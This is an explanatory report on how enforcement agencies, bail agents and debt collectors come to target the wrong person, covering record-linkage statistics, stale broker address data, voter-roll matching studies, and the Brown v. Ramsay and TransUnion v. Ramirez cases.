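# Wrong-person identification when AI helps locate people for arrest, detention or debt collection

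## How people are located for enforcement, and where the wrong person comes in

Wrong-person identification in enforcement means naming, visiting, arresting, detaining or billing someone other than the person being sought. Police, immigration officers, bail recovery agents and debt collectors all follow the same steps to find people. A case file names a target, whom the requester (the officer, agent or collector) has, or claims to have, a right to find. An analyst or software matches the target to a database record that gives an address. The requester then finds somebody at or near that address and acts.

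One immigration case from 2018 shows in unusual detail how officials locate a person, because prosecutors filed the officials' emails in court. The Intercept reconstructed the case and called the man Sid. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) periodically sends lists of people it has deported to an analysis centre, where a system compares their names with recent car registrations, utility bills and mailing addresses. These records come from other agencies and from companies that sell them. On 22 February the centre produced a lead on Sid and forwarded it to Los Angeles. An official at a support centre later found a Facebook account under Sid's very common legal name, and took his address and his parents' address from CLEAR, a commercial database that Thomson Reuters sells. Photographs on the account matched one of the addresses. Officers watched the account, and on 24 May they arrested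 Sid as he drove out of a shop's car park.

ICE had the right man. The photographs tied the Facebook account to an address in CLEAR, so the account and the commercial record very likely belonged to one family, but this did not show that the family's son was the man ICE had once deported. Showing that takes a fact that a namesake would not share, such as a date of birth or a fingerprint. The officials also had driver's licence information for Sid and his parents, which is better evidence of identity. Without it, a search that had settled on another man of the same name could have looked much the same until the arrest.

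### Three errors, and why they multiply

The process can fail in three ways. The requester may have the wrong record, either a namesake's or one that mixes two people's details. The record may be right but the address wrong, because the target moved out two years ago or only ever used it for post. Or both may be right but the person wrong, because the man who opens the door is the target's brother or the new tenant.

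Correcting one of these errors does not correct the others, and can make them worse. For example, if officers have a namesake's address and it is out of date, updating it will lead them to the namesake instead of an empty flat.

Errors at each step also compound. Suppose, using invented figures, that a search picks the right record 95% of the time. When the record is right, the address is correct and current 85% of the time, and when the address is right, the person officers take to be the target is the target 80% of the time. Of 1,000 searches, 950 would reach the right record, about 808 the right address and about 646 (65%) the right person. A requester who hears only about the 95% has no reason to expect that more than a third of the searches will fail.

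Some of the 354 failed searches end at an empty house, so not every failure harms a stranger. The multiplication also assumes that no step catches an earlier mistake, but a proper identity check at the end can do so. If all 354 searches led to the wrong person, and a check against a photograph and date of birth caught nine in ten, about 35 wrong people would remain. Improving the record match from 95% to 99%, with no such check, would make only about 27 more searches per thousand succeed. On these numbers, improving the last step helps most, though a requester who relies on it alone will still send officers to many wrong addresses.

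### Who searches, and on what authority

Police in the United States arrest people on a warrant signed by a judge, or without one if they have probable cause to believe the person committed a crime. They search their own criminal, licensing and vehicle records and buy commercial data. Immigration officers mostly work from administrative warrants, which an immigration official signs and no judge reviews.

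Bail recovery agents, who are private, look for defendants who have missed court after a bail company guaranteed their appearance. Their power to seize someone comes from the defendant's contract with that company and from state law, which varies widely. Debt collectors cannot detain anyone, but they can write, telephone and sue, and federal law lets them ask third parties where a debtor lives, within limits. When collectors pursue the wrong person, that person gets a stranger's bill or a court summons for a debt they never owed.

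Immigration enforcement is the biggest visible buyer among these. CBS News reported in *ICE detentions set Trump-era high in July, as immigration crackdown widens* (2026) that ICE's detentions in July 2026 were the highest for any month of the second Trump administration. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* that in September the agency was days from starting a $125 million contract to monitor 1 million people. An earlier contract with the defence company CACI, which ran from 2020 to 2025, had set the same figure. When ICE first canvassed the market for the new work, it asked for court and property records, social media posts, travel data, geolocation and whatever proprietary data the vendor held. Monitoring differs from finding an address, which ICE pays private skip-tracing firms to do, but both use much the same kinds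 of data. Even if only one record in a hundred belonged to the wrong person (again an invented rate), a list of a million would hold 10,000 such records.

According to a Brennan Center for Justice count examined in Biometric Update's *DHS surveillance spending tops $2.9B as domestic enforcement architecture expands* (2026), ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has also committed more money to technologies for watching, identifying, locating and profiling people. The total since January 2021 is more than $2.9 billion. DHS committed about $805 million of that in 2026, up to 26 July, which is more than in any full year from 2021 to 2025.

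### Skip tracing and data brokers

Skip tracing is the work of finding people who have moved or cannot be reached. The name comes from debtors who "skipped town", and debt recovery remains its most common use, according to Thomson Reuters' *How skip tracing can track down debtors in 2026*. The company lists the usual sources: court and property records, credit bureau data, utility and vehicle records, social media and proprietary databases. Thomson Reuters' *What is skip tracing* explains that tracers often start with details from the client, such as a full name, last known address, date of birth or Social Security number. Incomplete or incorrect details can therefore introduce errors before the tracer searches any database.

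Software then does much of the matching. CLEAR compares name, date of birth, address history, telephone numbers and relatives to separate people with similar names, according to Thomson Reuters' *Increase recovery and collection rates with intelligence‑driven skip tracing*. The company also advertises machine learning that finds what it calls "probable matches" from fragments, such as part of an address. These matches are only probable, and Thomson Reuters warns that limited, incomplete or outdated information produces false leads.

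Tracers rely on data brokers, companies that compile and sell records about people. Much of the brokers' address data comes from the "credit header", the section at the top of a credit report that lists a person's names, date of birth, current and former addresses, telephone number and Social Security number. *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2024), a proposal by the US consumer finance regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), to change this trade, explains the current rules. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures for maximum possible accuracy and gives people the right to see their files and dispute mistakes. The industry argues that these requirements don't apply to a header sold on its own because it is not a "consumer report", and courts have generally agreed.

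The CFPB wanted to bring headers under the Act, partly so that people could learn of and correct errors in their own identifying details. It dropped the plan the following May in *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025), a notice that kept the proposal's title. The rule would still have left government agencies with much of their access, because the Act already lets a credit bureau give any government agency a person's name, addresses and places of employment.

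Like others in the industry, Thomson Reuters says in small print beneath its article on tracking down debtors that its data are not a consumer report and that customers may not use them as a factor in "consumer debt collection decisioning". A collector may apparently use the product to find a debtor but not to decide how to treat them. This distinction gives very little protection to someone at the address who merely shares the debtor's name.

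Credit bureaus' header data also reaches other companies, which offer it to debt collectors, insurers and police, according to reporting by the news site 404 Media that the CFPB quotes. The CFPB's notes cite a Thomson Reuters announcement that CLEAR had added dates of birth from the headers of Equifax, one of the large credit bureaus. Two products that agree on an address may therefore be repeating a single entry, so their agreement corroborates the address only if they obtained it independently.

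### Leads and identifications

A lead is information that justifies further inquiry, while an identification establishes that a particular person is the target. The information the analysis centre sent to Los Angeles in February 2018 was a lead, and the officials there treated it as one by spending three months adding to it.

The trouble starts when people treat a lead as confirmed without any new evidence. An analyst's "possible match" can reach a field officer as an address on a list, with no sign that the match was uncertain. Sometimes the agency itself presents a match as certain. ICE has described the results of Mobile Fortify, a face-matching app its officers carry, as a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a case in which the app misidentified the same woman twice during an immigration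 raid. Even a strong face match is only a lead, and an agency that calls it definitive is telling its officers that they can stop checking.

### Where AI enters

AI is now used at several stages of locating someone. Language models extract addresses from warrants and criminal records, as in ELITE, a tool that the software company Palantir supplies to ICE. Other models sort, translate and summarise tips from the public. Face-matching software compares street photographs with government files. General-purpose assistants answer questions about where someone lives, and AI agents can run a whole search without anyone reading the intermediate results. ICE makes little use of agents so far, and its chief information officer, Dustin Goetz, said "we're not planning on it" (FedScoop, *ICE work with AI agents is minimal, CIO says*). Bail agents and private users can try AI agents without a chief information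 officer's approval.

The best public record of scale is the inventory of AI uses that DHS must publish. The January 2026 edition listed 238 uses, 86 of them for law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Customs and Border Protection had 83 of these uses and ICE had 51, nearly double ICE's number for 2024. MeriTalk counted 209 active projects in the same inventory, 30 of which involved facial recognition; retired entries probably explain most of the gap between the totals. DHS revised the list in July to show more than 50 "high-impact" uses and four retirements since January, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. The Justice Department's inventory lists 50 FBI uses, more than twice the FBI's earlier number, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom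 is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up*.

These totals count systems, not the searches each system runs or how many of those go wrong, and they may well be too low. DHS's inspector general found in February 2025 that the department had initially left 66 uses out of its reporting, including ICE's facial recognition. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS and ICE still fall short of even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

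The difference between a lead and an identification also has legal consequences in the inventory. White House rules classify an AI use as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. High-impact uses need testing, monitoring and an appeal process. In January DHS listed 46 uses that the rules presume to be high-impact but that it had decided were not. Its usual reason, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, was that the tool only supports a human decision. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls the appeal to human review a fallacy. Her objection has merit, but how far it applies depends on what the human does. If an officer checks an address from a tool against other evidence, the output was a lead, but if the officer drives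 there without checking it, the output was the principal basis for the visit, even if the inventory classifies the use as not high-impact.

### Who pays for the mistake

In an enforcement search, one person makes the request and another is harmed if the result is wrong. The wrong person does not know about the search and has not seen the records used in it. If a lender refuses someone because of a credit report, that person is entitled to a notice and can dispute the entry. Nobody sends a notice before an arrest, because a real target would leave. The checking therefore falls to the requester, who usually loses much less from a mistake than the wrong person does.

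It is also hard to contest a match afterwards. In January 2026, ICE was already using Mobile Fortify on the street but had not yet set up a way for people to contest its results. Court cases seldom reveal how officers found someone. Julie Mao, a lawyer at Just Futures Law, told The Intercept that the evidence the government hands over in immigration prosecutions is mostly about a person's identity and immigration history, and almost never about how officers located them. Sid's emails came out only because he faced a criminal charge and his public defender filed a motion that the government had to answer. Most people ICE deports face no criminal charge, and in their cases the agency very rarely discloses how the search was done.

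## Matching a name to the right record

Software that matches a target to a record has to find the right person even if a clerk misspelled the name, and it has to exclude people who merely have a similar name. Settings that catch more misspellings also tend to match more of the wrong people.

### Comparing two names

The simplest method, exact matching, accepts a record only if the names are identical letter for letter. It misses a target named Brown if a clerk typed "Browne", and it accepts the records of other people who share the target's name.

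Phonetic codes group names that sound alike. The best known, Soundex, dates from 1918. It keeps a name's first letter, ignores vowels and replaces the next few consonants with digits, using the same digit for similar sounds. Brown, Braun and Byrne all become B650, so a search for any of them returns all three. Soundex is based on English pronunciation, so it works less well for names from other languages.

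String similarity counts shared letters instead. Jaro–Winkler, a common measure for names, runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Software first counts the characters, c, that appear in both names at roughly the same position, then halves the number of those that are out of order to get t. The Jaro score is the average of three fractions: c over the length of the first name, c over the length of the second, and (c − t)/c. Winkler's refinement adds a tenth of the gap between that score and 1 for each identical opening letter, up to four letters. Brown and Browne score 0.94 before the refinement and 0.97 after it. Maria and Mario score 0.92 after it, so a cut-off of 0.9 would match Brown with Browne but could also return a man's record in a search for a woman.

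### Combining several fields

Similar names are weak evidence of a match, so linkage software usually adds up evidence from several fields. The standard method comes from the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, who in 1969 formalised earlier work by Howard Newcombe and colleagues. It was still widely used decades later, according to *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016).

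The method needs two probabilities for each field: m, the chance that the field agrees when two records belong to the same person, and u, the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. *Assessing the accuracy of record linkages with Markov chain based Monte Carlo* (2019) gives a simple way to estimate both, using pairs of records already known to belong to the same person or to different people and counting how often the field agrees in each group. m is below 1 because clerks make mistakes and people change their names, and u is above 0 because strangers share names and birthdays.

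A field that agrees adds its agreement weight, log₂(m/u), to the pair's score. A field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is negative. Each point gained doubles the odds that both records belong to one person, and each point lost halves them. Agreement on sex adds only about one point, because two strangers are the same sex about half the time. Agreement on a very rare name can add almost twenty.

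The software then compares the total with two cut-offs. It links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and leaves those in between to a clerk. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that Fellegi and Sunter showed this rule sends as few pairs as possible to the clerk for given error rates. A "possible match" in an enforcement database is, in effect, one of these in-between pairs, so the method calls for someone to look at the records before anyone relies on them.

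The weights add up correctly only if the fields agree or disagree independently. Fellegi and Sunter assumed this when they estimated m and u, according to *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020). The assumption often fails, most obviously within families.

A high score also doesn't show whether another record scored just as high. *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage via an extended MaCSim* (2020) describes a procedure in which software sorts pairs of records by score, links the top pair if it clears the cut-off, and discards every other pair that involves either record, even one in which a namesake has an identical score.

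### What a name and a birth date are worth

Suppose a pool of 100 million people includes the target, and one person in 10,000 has the target's name. Birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days. The value of m is 0.95 for the name and 0.97 for the birth date.

About 10,000 other people in the pool have the target's name. If only the name is compared, a matching record has about a 1 in 10,500 chance of being the target's, or 0.95/(0.95 + 10,000). Requiring the full birth date to match as well leaves an average of 0.46 namesakes (10,000/21,900). The target's own record matches on both fields with a probability of 0.95 × 0.97, or 0.92. A record that matches on both therefore has about a 67% chance of being the target's, or 0.92/(0.92 + 0.46).

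Adding the weights gives the same result. The name contributes 13.2 points and the date 14.4, a total of 27.6. Before any comparison, the odds that a given record is the target's are 1 in 100 million, or −26.6 points on the same scale. That leaves one point, which means the odds are about two to one that the record is the target's.

| What agrees | Other people expected to agree | Chance that a matching record is the target's |
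|---|---|---|
| Name held by 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | about 1 in 10,500 |
| The same name and the birth year | 167 | about 1 in 180 |
| The same name and the full birth date | 0.46 | about 67% |
| Name held by 1 in a million and the full birth date | 0.005 | about 99.5% |

A match on name and date of birth can be nearly certain or not much better than a coin toss, depending on how common the name is. An approximate age helps very little when the name is common. Adding a third identifier, such as the last four digits of a Social Security number, greatly reduces the doubt. Two strangers share those digits about once in 10,000 times, so if they match as well, the 67% rises above 99.9%.

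These results assume, among other things, that the details in the case file are right and that the target is in the pool. Someone with no car, credit or lease may not be. If the target has only an even chance of being in the pool, the 67% falls to 50%.

The chance that the target is in the pool also affects how far a requester can trust a search that returns a single record. If the target is certainly in the pool, a lone hit on the common name and full birth date is right about 96% of the time, because a namesake's record would normally appear alongside the target's. If the target has only an even chance of being there, a lone hit is right about 65% of the time, though the search result looks the same in both cases.

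The calculation also treats birth dates as evenly spread and unrelated to names, and neither is true. If a first name was fashionable for 20 of the 60 years, and everyone who has it was born in those years, the 67% drops to about 40%.

### Evidence from voter rolls

The best large tests of matching by name and birth date come from research on double voting. US voter files cover most adults, and the public versions have few other identifiers.

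*One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) estimates how many people voted twice in the 2012 presidential election. After dropping unreliable entries from a national file of 126 million vote records, the researchers kept 104 million and found 763,133 pairs with the same first name, last name and full date of birth. For each combination of name and birth year, they calculated how many pairs should share a birthday by chance and subtracted that number. About 21,700 apparent double votes remained, so roughly 97% of the pairs were two different people. Most of the remaining cases may not be real double votes either. The researchers calculated that nearly all of them could be explained if poll workers and clerks had wrongly recorded whether someone voted for 1.3% of registrations.

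Researchers can overestimate double voting if they assume that birthdays are evenly spread, as McDonald and Levitt (2008) did in an earlier study. They found 884 matching pairs among New Jersey's votes in the 2004 election. They then simulated how many pairs chance would produce, drawing birth years from voters' actual ages but treating every day of the year as equally likely, and concluded that between 300 and 500 people had voted twice. Goel and colleagues applied that method to their own national sample and got about 200,000 double votes, roughly ten times their own estimate.

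Most of that gap arises because first names go in and out of fashion, so people with the same name tend to be close in age. Birthdays are also spread unevenly within a year. More Americans are born on weekdays than at weekends, and more in autumn than in other seasons. Women called June tend to have birthdays in June, and many Josefinas were born on 19 March, the name's feast day.

In the national file, 14% of the vote records had a birthday on the first of a month, when about 3% should. Election officials sometimes enter such a date when they don't know the real one. If software treats these placeholders as real birthdates, it will match two strangers who have the same name and placeholder date.

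To check their estimate, Goel and colleagues used data from the Interstate Crosscheck Program, in which states compared their voter registrations to find duplicates. Crosscheck flagged any two registrations in different states with the same first name, last name and date of birth. Iowa gave the researchers its list of 100,140 flagged pairs from 2012, which showed whether the last four digits of the Social Security number also matched. Both records included those digits in 34,900 pairs, and the digits differed in 8,913 of these, so about a quarter of these matches on name and full birth date were two different people. The share was 30% in the 2014 list.

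The researchers then looked only at pairs in which both registrations had cast a vote in 2012. The digits agreed in 7 of those pairs and differed in 1,476. The same matching rule, applied to the same list, was right about 74% of the time for finding duplicate registrations and about 0.5% of the time for finding double voters. The rates differ because many people move and leave an old registration behind, while hardly anyone votes twice. The chance that a match is correct depends on how likely it was that a real match existed, which a confidence score computed from the fields alone cannot show. An agency looking for one person who certainly has a driving licence is in a much better position than one that checks a list of deported people against every new utility account, because most people on that list will have no account.

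In 65% of Iowa's flagged pairs, at least one record lacked the Social Security digits, so election officials often had no quick way to tell a good match from a bad one. Some states still acted on uncertain matches. Indiana told its registrars to cancel a registration when another state had a newer one with the same name and birth date. Counting only pairs whose digits agreed, Goel and colleagues estimated that cancelling older registrations would obstruct about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented.

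Matching is less reliable when only part of the birth date is known. *Pence's voter fraud commission will almost certainly find thousands of duplicate registrations*, published in Good Authority, describes a test in which researchers built a file of more than 150 million voters that contained no duplicates, then compared it with itself after removing some of the detail. The chance of a false duplicate was 36.2% with only a name and birth year, and 58.6% with a name and birth decade. The article also reports that 4,333 full names were each shared by at least 1,000 voters.

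### Whose names go wrong most often

A linkage model's average accuracy hides large differences between people. Goel and colleagues point out that most linkage models consider only whether two fields agree, not which value they share. Agreement on a very common surname therefore counts as much as agreement on a rare one, and the software overestimates the likelihood of a match most for people with the most namesakes. In the United States, surnames are more concentrated among Hispanic and Asian people than among white people, so this error does not affect these groups equally.

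Names from other languages are also hard to match. One Arabic name can appear as Mohammed, Muhammad or Mohamed, depending on who wrote it down. Chinese, Vietnamese and Hungarian speakers put the family name first, and a clerk may enter the two parts in either order. Many Spanish speakers have two surnames, but an English-language form has room for only one, so María García López may be under García in one database and López in another. Dropping a surname also makes a name more common. If one person in a million has the full name but one in 10,000 has the shortened one, the chance in the worked example falls from 99.5% to 67%.

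An agency that misses people because of spelling will usually loosen its matching, which makes it more likely to misidentify others with similar names. Suppose looser matching raises m for the name from 0.95 to 0.99 but makes five times as many people count as namesakes. The software misses fewer targets, but the chance that a given match is right falls from 67% to about 30%.

A missing middle name has the same effect, since it might have been the only part of the name that distinguished two people. AI assistants that compile answers from web pages can also combine details about different people with the same name, often without showing which page each detail came from.

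Relatives are the hardest case for software that matches records by adding up weights. An official at San Diego County's elections office told the Los Angeles Times (2016) about twins with nearly identical names who lived with their father. One twin shared a name with the father, and the county's system kept trying to send the three voters a single ballot.

Suppose a collector is looking for a father whose adult son has the same name and lives at the same address. In the worked example, the shared name adds 13.2 points. If three other people live at the address and m for addresses is 0.9, the shared address adds another 24.8. The son's different birth date subtracts only 5.1, because the software allows for typing errors in dates. The total corresponds to a chance of about 99% that father and son are the same person. Each weight is reasonable by itself, but the sum is wrong because name and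 address are not independent, since sons often live with their fathers and sometimes have their names.

Even a birth date can fail to distinguish members of the same family. Goel and colleagues found seven states with a significant number of paired voters who had the same name, address and date of birth. Many of these pairs had different suffixes, such as Sr. and Jr. The researchers suspected that they were fathers and sons mistakenly recorded with the same birth date.

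### Peter Sean Brown

ICE twice mistook Peter Sean Brown, a US citizen born in Philadelphia in 1968, for Peter Davis Brown, a noncitizen with a final order of removal. A federal judge in the Southern District of Florida explained how this happened in *Brown v. Ramsay* (2025).

ICE first mistook Peter Brown for another man of the same name in 2005. It issued a detainer for him, which is a request that a jail hold someone past their release so that immigration officers can collect them. He spent nearly a full day in detention in New Jersey before ICE realised its error. Someone then added comments to his profile in ICE's database, noting that there were two Peter Browns and that his photographs and fingerprints "were used in error".

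On 5 April 2018, sheriff's deputies in Monroe County, Florida, arrested Brown for a probation violation and sent his fingerprints to the FBI. A check against DHS databases produced a "possible match" to immigration records. This first link came from his fingerprints rather than his name, probably because his prints were still attached to the other man's file. An ICE officer searched several databases but did not interview him. The comments about the two Peter Browns were on the first page of his profile, and many ICE officers opened the database before the agency issued a new detainer the next day.

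The removal warrant gave the full name as "Peter Brown". ICE had left out the middle name, the simplest fact that separated the two men. The date of birth in the papers was the jailed man's own, so anyone who compared the papers with the prisoner would have found that both name and birth date matched. This confirmed only that ICE had asked for the man in the cell, not that he was the man with the removal order. The detainer also had a ticked box for "biometric confirmation" of identity. Separately, the jail's online inmate locator listed him with a wrong birth date and a height of 7 feet, when he was 5 feet 7, according to Vice's *A Jail Working With ICE Held a US Citizen for Deportation*.

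Brown repeatedly told jail staff that he was a citizen and said so in four written complaints. He testified that he offered many times to have his birth certificate sent. His manager also called to say he was a citizen. The jail's own records listed his citizenship and Philadelphia birthplace in many places. He called the ICE number on the detainer twice and got a loop of recorded messages, then a line that nobody answered. In reply to one complaint, staff said it was not up to them to judge whether the hold was valid.

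On 26 April a state judge ordered Brown's release on the probation matter. The jail kept him because of the detainer and handed him to ICE overnight. As he left, deputies sang the theme from *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*, a television comedy about a man from Philadelphia. ICE agents interviewed him on 27 April, looked at his birth certificate and Florida's driver records, and let him go. The ACLU of Florida, which represented him, says in *Brown v. Ramsay* that a friend had sent the certificate to an ICE agent at the last minute. Brown's lawsuit alleged that he had lost his restaurant job by then, Courthouse News reported.

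The sheriff, Rick Ramsay, told WOSU (2018) that he had no legal authority to release someone held on an ICE matter. An official of the National Sheriffs' Association said Brown should be suing ICE. This defence has some force, since ICE made the original mistake and could have avoided it. But detainers are requests that a jail can decline, and an ICE official testified that a call from the jail could have led ICE to investigate and cancel the detainer. In May 2025 the judge ruled that ICE had lacked probable cause, which the sheriff did not contest. She also held that a jail with information that a prisoner is a citizen must check it but may choose how. The parties settled, and the case ended that August.

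Temme's *Brooklyn Man Held on Someone Else's Immigration Detainer* describes a similar case from 2013, in which a New York jail held Luis Hernandez, also a US citizen, on a detainer meant for a Honduran man. As with Brown, the same mix-up happened twice to David Sosa, whom Florida deputies arrested both times on a warrant for another David Sosa. Correcting a mistaken arrest does not fix the record that led to it, and adding a note to the file does not help if officers can issue papers without reading it.

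### TransUnion v. Ramirez

Brown's case began with a misfiled fingerprint, while Sergio Ramirez was flagged because of his name alone. In February 2011 he tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in California, and the dealer ran a credit check with TransUnion, one of the large credit bureaus. The report had an alert that his name was a "potential match" to one on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The dealership would not sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name.

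TransUnion had sold these alerts since 2002. Its software compared only first and last names, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Transunion LLC v. Ramirez* notes that the product generated many false positives. Nixon Peabody's *Son of Spokeo Article III standing in class actions* (2021) notes that TransUnion left out birth dates, Social Security numbers and even middle initials. A credit bureau holds birth dates for most of its customers, so comparing them with any dates on the government's list would have needed little new information. As with the double voters, real matches were so rare that almost any alert based on a name alone would be false.

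Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 other people with alerts in their files. A jury awarded them $8 million in statutory damages and $52 million in punitive damages, the National Law Review reported. TransUnion argued that the label "potential match" was not technically false and so could not defame anyone. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, according to the Impact Fund's *SCOTUS Rules on TransUnion v. Ramirez Class Action*. Calling a match "potential" is therefore not a reliable defence once someone else acts on it.

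The Court also held that only 1,853 class members could sue for damages in federal court. TransUnion had sent reports with the alert about them to third parties, which was a concrete harm. The other 6,332 had the same false alert on file, but nobody outside the company had received it in the period at issue. The case later settled for $9 million, with estimated payments of more than $2,000 each, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ramirez Case Reaches Final Approval of Class Settlement* (2023).

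Under the ruling, people whom a database confuses with a target may have no federal claim for damages while the false match is unused, and its first use may be to send officers to them.

### The 2021 opinion against name-only matching

A few months after the ruling, the CFPB issued an advisory opinion meant to settle the matter for the whole credit-reporting industry. *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021) concluded that companies breach the accuracy duty in the Fair Credit Reporting Act when they attach information to a person solely because first and last names are identical or similar. The bureau was mainly concerned about people who lose a job or a home because a background screener attributes a stranger's record to them, according to Reg Report's *Bureau opinion affirms name-only matching by background screeners violates FCRA* (2021).

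The CFPB withdrew the opinion on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The bureau rescinded or withdrew most of its rules and guidance after the change of administration, according to a survey by the law firm Hudson Cook (2026).

People can still sue over a report that relies on a name alone, because the opinion interpreted a duty that Congress wrote into the Act, and withdrawing the opinion did not remove that duty. But they can no longer cite the opinion as the regulator's current view, and companies have less reason to fear enforcement by the regulator.

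Even in force, the opinion would have done little for most people whom enforcement officers mistake for a target. It applied only to consumer reports. Data brokers say their address searches are not consumer reports, and police and immigration officers do not prepare consumer reports when they match names in their own databases.

### Signs of a bad match

A requester can often see from the record itself that a match is weak. It then helps to compare an identifier that the two candidates would not share, taken from a source that did not produce the match. Brown's birth date was not an independent check because it came from the source that produced the match. For the target, the best source is usually the records from the original case, such as the photograph and fingerprints that officers took when they first arrested that person.

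| Sign | What may have happened | Identifier that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The name is common and the record has no birth date | The record is a namesake's | Full date of birth, then the last four digits of the Social Security number |
| The record has only an age or birth year | Many namesakes fit equally well | Full date of birth |
| The birthday is the first of a month | A clerk entered a placeholder | Date of birth from a birth certificate or passport |
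| One record lacks a middle name, or the two differ | Two people share a first and last name | Full middle name, then a photograph or fingerprints |
| The name fits only after respelling, reordering or dropping a surname | Loose matching found someone else | Passport number, or the immigration file number |
| Name and address agree but the birth date or suffix does not | The record is a parent's or child's | Full date of birth and suffix, checked against a driving licence |
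| Two people of the same age, surname and address have similar first names | The record is a twin's | Social Security number or fingerprints |
| Height or another physical detail is far off | The file mixes two people | Photograph and fingerprints from the target's original case |
| The file mentions an earlier mix-up, or the person says there was one | An old error is still in the data | Birth certificate, and a fresh comparison with the target's original fingerprints |

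## Checking whether an address is current

Even the right person's record can give an address that person left years ago. A broker's file usually lists several addresses, and the requester has to work out which, if any, is where the target lives now.

### How an address enters a file, and why it stays

When someone opens a credit card or changes the address on one, the address reaches ICE through a chain of companies, according to 404 Media's *You Opened a Credit Card. ICE Now Knows Where You Live*. Toohey (2026) summarises the route in *Open a credit card, and ICE learns where you live*: banks pass the details to credit bureaus, and two of these, Equifax and Experian, supply their credit headers to CLEAR. ICE also uses other records, including vehicle, utility and housing records, according to *American Dragnet*, a Georgetown report.

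None of these sources records where a person currently lives. A property deed names the owner, who may rent the house to someone else. A vehicle registration lists the address the owner put on the form, which may be a parent's, and nobody looks at it again until renewal. The postal service's forwarding file covers only people who reported that they were moving.

A utility account names whoever pays the bill. In 2019 a Thomson Reuters specialist told a Texas sheriff's office that CLEAR's utility data could find "people who are not easily traceable via traditional sources", according to The Baron's *ICE used Thomson Reuters database to pursue immigration violations* (2021). But people who are hard to trace elsewhere leave few other records to check the utility entry against.

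Old addresses stay in the files because companies report when someone moves in but almost never when they move out. A tenant who moves gives the new address to the bank and the employer, but may forget to update a store card. If the card company keeps sending the old address to the credit bureau every month, the entry looks current long after the tenant has left.

Shared accounts cause a different error. If a couple divorces and both names stay on the mortgage, the former husband's file can keep listing the house where only his former wife lives. A parent who co-signs a child's car loan may have the child's address added to their file. Toohey reports that one Thomson Reuters employee told 404 Media the data are "way worse than people expect" and described profiles that included a relative's address because of a shared bill. The target may never have lived at such an address, so a more recent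 copy of the same entry would not fix the error.

### How fast an address goes out of date

If a share r of people moves each year, the chance that someone stays at the same address for one year is 1 − r. The chance of staying for t years in a row is (1 − r)^t, assuming the chance of moving is the same every year and does not depend on earlier years.

In recent years, r for the whole US population has been between about 8% and 12%, depending on which Census Bureau survey is used. Renters move much more often than owners, and 20% is a reasonable round figure for renters.

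| Years since the address was known to be right | 8% move each year | 12% move each year | 20% move each year (renters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 88% | 80% |
| 3 | 78% | 68% | 51% |
| 5 | 66% | 53% | 33% |
| 10 | 43% | 28% | 11% |

A renter's address is more likely to be wrong than right after a little over three years. Somebody else has usually moved in by then, so officers who go there will probably meet the new occupant instead of the person they are looking for.

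An address's age should be counted from the last time anyone had good evidence that the target lived there, not from the date of the search or the date a company last sent the entry to a broker. Suppose a renter gave a lender an address four years ago and the lender resent it last month. The address is 41% likely to be right, but counting from last month would make it look about 98% likely.

The formula wrongly treats everyone as equally likely to move, and the error matters for enforcement. If half the population moves at 4% a year and half at 20%, the average is still 12%, but 57% of people are at the same address after five years instead of the 53% in the table. Most of them are in the half that moves less often. Only 33% of the other half remain, and people who have to be traced are more likely to be in that half.

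A requester often starts a search because the target has failed to respond, which is further evidence that the address is not current. Suppose an address has a 60% chance of being current, a target who still lives there would ignore a letter half the time, and a target who doesn't would never reply. If no reply comes, the chance that the address is current falls to 43%, or 0.30/(0.30 + 0.40).

### Tests of commercial address histories

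The formula also assumes that the address was right to begin with. The best-known tests of this assumption come from epidemiologists, who buy address histories to estimate people's past exposure to pollution.

*Accuracy of Commercially Available Residential Histories for Epidemiologic Studies* (Jacquez et al., 2011) compared address histories from the data broker LexisNexis with the past homes that 946 participants in a Michigan bladder cancer study had already listed. Roughly 70% of the addresses matched.

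In *Assessment of Residential History Generation Using a Public-Record Database*, Wheeler and Wang (2015) repeated the exercise with participants from many states and tested two LexisNexis services. The basic service matched 72% of detailed addresses and the enhanced service matched 87%. When only city and state had to match, the rates were 77% and 90%. The enhanced service covered 86% of the time people had spent at the addresses they reported. Match rates varied from state to state.

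These are good results for an epidemiologist, but they are less useful to a requester than they seem. They measure how many of a person's real homes the broker found, while an officer needs to know how many of the broker's addresses are the person's home now. If a broker returns six addresses that include all four homes a person has had, the match rate is 100%, but the person lives at no more than one of the six today.

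The participants were also easy cases. They had volunteered for health research and told the researchers where they had lived. The Michigan sample was mostly older people, who tend to have long credit histories and move rarely. Neither study tested recent immigrants, whose files are short, or people who avoid contact and have reasons not to share a new address. Those are two of the groups enforcement agencies search for most, and error rates for them could be much higher.

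### Addresses that people give the government

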